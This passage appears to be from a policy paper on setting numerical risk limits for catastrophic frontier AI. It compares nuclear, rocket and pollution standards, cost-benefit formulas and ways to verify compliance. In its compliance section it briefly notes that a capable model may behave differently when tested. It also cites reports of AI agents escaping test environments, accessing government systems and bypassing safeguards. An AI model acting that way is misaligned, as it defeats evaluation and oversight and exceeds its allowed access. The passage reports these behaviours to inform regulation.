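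In Gan's main case, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, with much of the extra safety work done early. The chance of losing control of AI falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. These results depend on an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. Computing power for safety work can come from customer services or from capability research. For the same reduction in risk, customers lose less when it comes from their services if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of the computing power once the capability research is finished. Below that share, they lose less if capability research is slowed instead. The comparison also depends on how much a developer already spends on research. At one company whose 2026 accounts Gan examined, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving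 paying customers. In the model, customers of a developer like that would lose less if research were slowed, even if they could use all the computing power later freed from research.

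## Deriving a tolerable probability

A net-benefit calculation shows whether a particular limit is worth having. To find the best limit this way, an agency has to start with a loose one and tighten it until the next step would cost more than the harm it avoids. Agencies that regulate reactors, rockets and toxic pollution have instead set numerical limits directly, mostly by comparing a new risk with familiar ones.

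### Tightening the limit step by step

Suppose developers could meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, instead of the sample rule's 1 in 10,000, by spending another $15 billion at the start. The yearly chance of an incident would fall by a further 9 in 100,000, avoiding nine expected deaths a year. Avoiding them is worth $117 million a year, or about $1.7 billion over 20 years at a 3 percent discount rate, which is far less than the extra cost. The stricter limit costs as much as the first tenfold cut but avoids only a tenth as many deaths, because the first cut already removed most of the risk. It would be justified only if it cost less than $1.7 billion, or if an incident would kill more than about 860,000 people.

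The same test applies to the limit of 1 in 10,000. The sample rule passes at 3 percent when the whole reduction from the baseline of 1 in 1,000 is evaluated at once, but a looser limit might do better. The table uses an assumed cost of about $4.5 billion for each halving of the risk, so a tenfold cut costs $15 billion.

| Yearly limit | Cost of this step | Benefit of this step | Net benefits of the whole rule |
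|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 1 in 3,000 | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 1 in 5,000 | $3.3 billion | $2.6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4.5 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $15 billion | $1.7 billion | −$10.9 billion |

Net benefits are highest at a limit of about 1 in 3,000, where they are more than twice those of the sample rule. At a 7 percent discount rate the sample rule fails, but a limit of 1 in 2,000 would pass with net benefits of $2.4 billion. An agency that analysed only one limit would not find these differences.

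Under these assumptions, the best limit is

p = k ÷ (2.3 × M × L),

where k is the cost of each tenfold cut, L is the loss from one incident and M is the present-value multiplier (14.9 at 3 percent over 20 years). The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. At a limit of 1 in 10,000, lowering the risk by another 1 percent costs about $65 million and avoids harm worth $19 million. At 1 in 1,000, the same 1 percent cut costs $65 million and avoids $193 million.

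The smooth cost curve is the weakest part of this calculation. A developer either builds a secure data centre or doesn't, and a partly secured one may give very little protection. Nobody has published estimates of what it costs to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a given factor. An agency may therefore be able to show that a limit is worth its cost, but not that it is the best limit.

### Why the limit has to vary with the death toll

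If an incident would kill 10 million Americans instead of 100,000, tightening the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 is worth about $174 billion and easily passes the cost-benefit test. The formula then gives a best limit of about 1 in 300,000. For an incident that killed 51 people, just above the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, no limit could justify spending $15 billion.

A single probability limit for every "catastrophe" would treat an incident that kills 51 people the same as one that kills 10 million. An annual limit of 1 in 10,000 allows an expected 0.005 deaths a year from the first and 1,000 from the second. A limit strict enough for the larger incident would make developers spend far too much on preventing the smaller one.

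Safety engineers deal with this by drawing a curve. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least that many people. The limit is a downward-sloping line, and a facility passes if its curve stays below it. The British engineer Reginald Farmer proposed an early version for reactors in 1967, using the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of deaths.

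The slope of the line determines how much more strictly the rule treats large accidents. If the allowed probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times less likely. The US Bureau of Reclamation uses such a line for its dams, where an expected loss of more than one life per 1,000 years strengthens the case for repairs. The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites has a steeper line. It sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with ten deaths, and an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely.

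The next table applies both slopes to AI, starting from the limit of 1 in 3,000 for 100,000 deaths.

| Deaths in one incident | Proportional line | Steeper, Dutch-style line |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 30 million |

The proportional line follows from the formula, since the best limit falls as the loss grows. It would be easier to defend under the 2003 Circular A-4, which uses expected value as the central estimate. The steeper line assumes that deaths are worse when they happen together, and there is little evidence for that. Congress could still choose the steeper line, because voters may differ from economists in how much they fear one huge disaster.

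A curve can also reject the safer of two facilities, as the British statisticians Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander showed in 1997. A plant that slightly exceeds the line for one size of accident fails, even if it is far below the line everywhere else, while a plant just under the line at every size passes and may kill more people on average. The proportional line also lets every tenfold range of severity add the same number of expected deaths, about 77 a year in the table above, so an agency would need to cap the total as well. It would also have to add up benefits across the whole curve, since a measure such as protecting a model's weights from theft makes both small and large incidents less likely.

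### Limits that other agencies have fixed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for power reactors in 1986. For people living within a mile of a plant, one goal limits the average chance of prompt death in a reactor accident to a thousandth of the chance of dying in all other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million a year. Another limits the added risk of fatal cancer within ten miles to a thousandth of the risk from other causes, or about 2 in a million a year. The commission thought additions this small would give neighbours no special reason to worry, and it did not consider cost in setting either figure. Its staff also use a working target of no more than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

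The goals do not bind plant owners. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the commission may not consider cost in deciding what protection is "adequate", but may consider it when requiring improvements beyond that level. Such an upgrade to an existing plant must make it substantially safer, and the added safety must justify the cost.

To make that comparison, staff put a dollar value on radiation dose. They use $5,200 for each person-rem avoided. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. They get this figure by multiplying a VSL of $9 million by the estimated chance of fatal cancer from one rem, 5.8 in 10,000. Suppose an upgrade costs $20 million and removes a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a release that would expose the public to 10 million person-rem. Over 30 years, it avoids an expected 3,000 person-rem, worth $15.6 million before discounting. That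 is less than the upgrade costs, so it fails unless it also avoids enough property damage to make up the difference.

The commission's staff sometimes consider more than the quantified costs and benefits. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, they recommended filters on the emergency vents of some reactors, although the quantified benefits fell short of the cost. The commission decided in 2015 not to require them. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, required the commission to reconsider its assumption that even a very small dose of radiation adds a proportional risk of cancer. Dropping that assumption would remove much of the calculated benefit of many upgrades, because a severe accident would give many distant people a small dose each.

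The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the expected number of public casualties (deaths and serious injuries) from a commercial rocket launch to 1 in 10,000, and any individual's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million. The FAA took its original limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches from Air Force practice, which aimed to make launches no more dangerous to people below than ordinary aircraft overhead. That limit applied separately to debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the FAA replaced it with one limit for all three, rounding their total of 90 in a million up to 1 in 10,000 because, it argued, the calculations were too uncertain to support more than one significant digit. Cost mattered indirectly, since the change spared companies and the government the expense of waivers for launches that slightly exceeded the old limit.

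An expected-casualty limit treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty the same as a 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000 casualties. The FAA therefore requires separate protection against failures with severe consequences. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Transportation Department to reconsider the launch regulations that contain these limits.

When cleaning up toxic waste sites under the Superfund programme, the EPA generally accepts an added lifetime cancer risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and starts from the stricter end. It uses similar numbers for toxic air pollution, in two stages. First, without considering cost, it decides whether the most exposed person's lifetime risk is acceptable, and it presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account. The EPA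 settled on these figures in 1989 after comparing them with risks that people face in everyday life. In July 2025 President Trump gave dozens of plants that sterilise medical equipment a two-year exemption from a 2024 rule on a cancer-causing gas, but this did not change the EPA's risk range.

These numbers lead to very different tolerable probabilities for an incident that kills 100,000 Americans. The next table treats a year of AI use as equivalent to one launch.

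| Existing limit | Yearly chance of the incident it would allow |
|---|---|
| EPA, 1 in 10,000 over a 70-year life | 1 in 210 |
| FAA, 1 in a million for one person | 1 in 290 |
| Nuclear goal for prompt deaths | 1 in 590 |
| EPA, 1 in a million over a 70-year life | 1 in 21,000 |
| FAA, expected casualties | 1 in a billion |

Three of the five standards would allow the sample rule's baseline of 1 in 1,000, because they limit the risk to any one person and each American's share of the danger is tiny. The FAA's limit on total casualties is 100,000 times stricter than the sample rule's. Meeting it would take six tenfold cuts from the baseline. At $15 billion each, those cuts would cost $90 billion and avoid harm worth about $19 billion. The nuclear target for core damage matches the sample rule's 1 in 10,000 only by coincidence, since a damaged core need not kill anyone, as the partial meltdown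 at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed.

The two-stage approach of the nuclear commission and the EPA is more useful to an AI agency than any of their numbers. Both agencies first set a minimum level of protection without considering cost, then weigh the cost of going further. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a similar British nuclear standard, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the gain. Congress could set a ceiling on AI risk as a political judgement, and the agency could apply the step-by-step test to risks below that ceiling.

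### What has been proposed for frontier AI

Researchers have proposed that regulators or developers set numerical limits on risk, but have mostly not recommended a figure. Akash Wasil and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers of high-risk systems should have to show that they keep risks below acceptable thresholds. That year Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a developer may release a model. They suggested using risk thresholds mainly to work out which capabilities should trigger safeguards.

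The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have accepted a chance of slightly under three in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI developers to calculate the equivalent chance of losing control of their systems. For an incident that killed every American, the formula above gives a limit of about 1 in 10 million a year at the sample rule's costs, about a thirtieth of Compton's figure. That limit doesn't account for people abroad or later generations.

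The AI Futures Project has described a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the project's worked example, in which three companies race through 18 months of very rapid progress. The cap lowers the chance of catastrophe in that period from 75 percent at full speed to about 40 percent, or from 25 percent to 10 in an alternative case. These figures are illustrative inputs, not estimates, and the catastrophe is far larger than the 50 deaths in current bills. They still show that a cap's net benefits depend heavily on the starting risk. Cutting the risk from 75 percent to 40 could bring enormous net benefits, though hardly anyone would call 40 percent tolerable.

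Companies' own policies rarely contain probabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. One common element is the capability threshold, the point at which a model could pose severe risk and needs new safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses such thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, followed by risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic's boundary was also qualitative in November 2025, and quotes the company as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" in one area.

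Meta's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to how someone might cause them. The test is then whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. This test could miss a model that doubles the chance of an attack someone could already carry out, whereas a cost-benefit analysis would count the full increase.

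Some proposals would move these decisions from companies to the government. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November hosted by the Washington Sun, calls for official AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The federal standards institute NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards each requires. These bodies would test the levels and safeguards against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

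The paper bases this scale on two existing systems and sets no probability. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities by how much harm their material could do if it escaped, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention matches laboratory precautions to the danger of the germs inside. Neither system requires an estimate of the yearly chance of an accident before precautions are chosen. But deciding how strong the safeguards at each level should be still implies a view about how much risk may remain.

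In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

### Showing that a developer complies

A record without incidents cannot show that a developer meets a very low limit on their probability. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of an incident is below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 years without one. Flight-control software has the same problem. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that nobody could test it for long enough to confirm the failure rate that aviation authorities wanted, which was one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

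Other fields avoid this problem by calculating the probability from separate estimates. The FAA can combine a rocket's chance of failing, estimated from past launches, with where the debris would fall and how many people live there. Nuclear engineers estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and how those failures could combine. A licence holder then complies by producing an acceptable calculation and does not have to prove the true probability. Under an AI rule, the agency could likewise specify the method, and outside assessors could check the inputs. State legislators disagree about requiring such checks. CSIS reports that California and New York removed mandatory third-party evaluation from their AI bills before passing them, while Illinois required it.

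Calculations can still be wrong. Five power reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 14,500 reactor-years worldwide up to 2011, or about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years. That is more than three times the American target for core damage, although many of those reactor-years came from foreign designs under other regulators. People assessing AI risk would have weaker evidence, because they lack a full list of the ways a model might fail and a capable model may behave differently when someone is testing it.

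The nuclear commission studies near misses, equipment failures that could have led to core damage, and estimates how close each one came. The Commons committee describes AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. An agency that collected reports of such incidents could estimate how often the early steps towards a catastrophe occur, and revise the calculation behind the limit when those steps became more common.

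Capability triggers make compliance easier to check. Suppose an agency estimates that a model able to help novices make a pathogen would, without safeguards, create a 1 in 500 yearly chance of catastrophe. Safeguards that stop 95 percent of attempts would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. If 59 test attempts in a row fail, testers can be 95 percent confident that the safeguards stop at least 95 percent of attempts, provided the tests resemble what real attackers would try. The rule would require a tested level of protection, and the probability of catastrophe would appear only in the analysis that justified the rule.

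That seems the better arrangement for now, but it moves the uncertainty to the 1 in 500. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that capability thresholds are a proxy and don't directly express likelihood or harm, and that many developers now judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline but choose different baselines. One developer could therefore find that a model adds a lot of risk while another finds that the same model adds almost none. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, explores conditions under which the chance of crossing a critical threshold converges with the chance of extreme losses. If such conditions held for AI, limiting the first chance would also limit the second. But Perrier offers the link as a hypothesis, and a regulator would still have to find the threshold for a real model.

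### Risk that accumulates across models

Ten developers each exactly at a limit of 1 in 10,000 would together pose a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, the sample rule's baseline. If the limit applied to each model instead, fifty models could pose a combined yearly risk of 1 in 200. Regulators already accept this accumulation in other fields. The nuclear target applies to each reactor, so all of the roughly 94 reactors in the United States could meet it and core damage could still occur about once a century. The FAA's limit applies to each launch, so total expected casualties can rise with every additional launch.

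An agency could instead set a national limit and divide it among developers. A limit of 1 in 10,000, split equally among three companies, would allow each about 1 in 30,000. Equal shares would be simple but would treat a company with one little-used model the same as one with a billion users. Shares based on use would reward the largest companies and leave little room for new ones. A market in shares could solve part of this problem, though buyers and sellers would be trading a quantity they can only estimate.

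Some models would also use up their share permanently, because the risk from published weights remains even after the developer moves on to safer models. The Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, and a national limit would need them too.

Companies also affect one another's behaviour. In every case reported from the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, removing the contest between companies first closes most of the gap between racing and coordinating. A cap on each company would leave much of that contest in place, and every company would still want the assessor to find its faster plan just within the limit.

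### Keeping the number up to date

A fixed number can stay in force long after its basis has changed. The nuclear commission's staff valued a person-rem at $1,000 for about two decades, then raised it to $2,000 in 1995 and to $5,200 only in 2022. For much of that time, plant upgrades were judged using an outdated value of life.

The best limit for AI could change much faster. If new safety techniques reduced the cost of each tenfold cut in probability from $15 billion to $1.5 billion, the formula's limit would fall from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000. It would fall further if models became able to cause far deadlier incidents. A developer that had met the old limit would have little reason to reduce risk further unless the rule also required improvements worth their cost.

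Regular review is the obvious remedy. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Under Secretary review the framework regulations at least yearly, and revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. Each substantial change might still need OIRA review and public comment, which together can take most of a year. An agency could shorten the process by setting the ceiling in the rule and putting the testing methods in guidance, although OIRA reviews important guidance too.

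The SAFE AI Act would rely less on estimating a probability. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. Inspectors can measure computing power directly, and slower growth would give an agency more time to revise its other limits. But a limit on computing power can become outdated too, because better algorithms let developers build a more dangerous model with the same number of chips.
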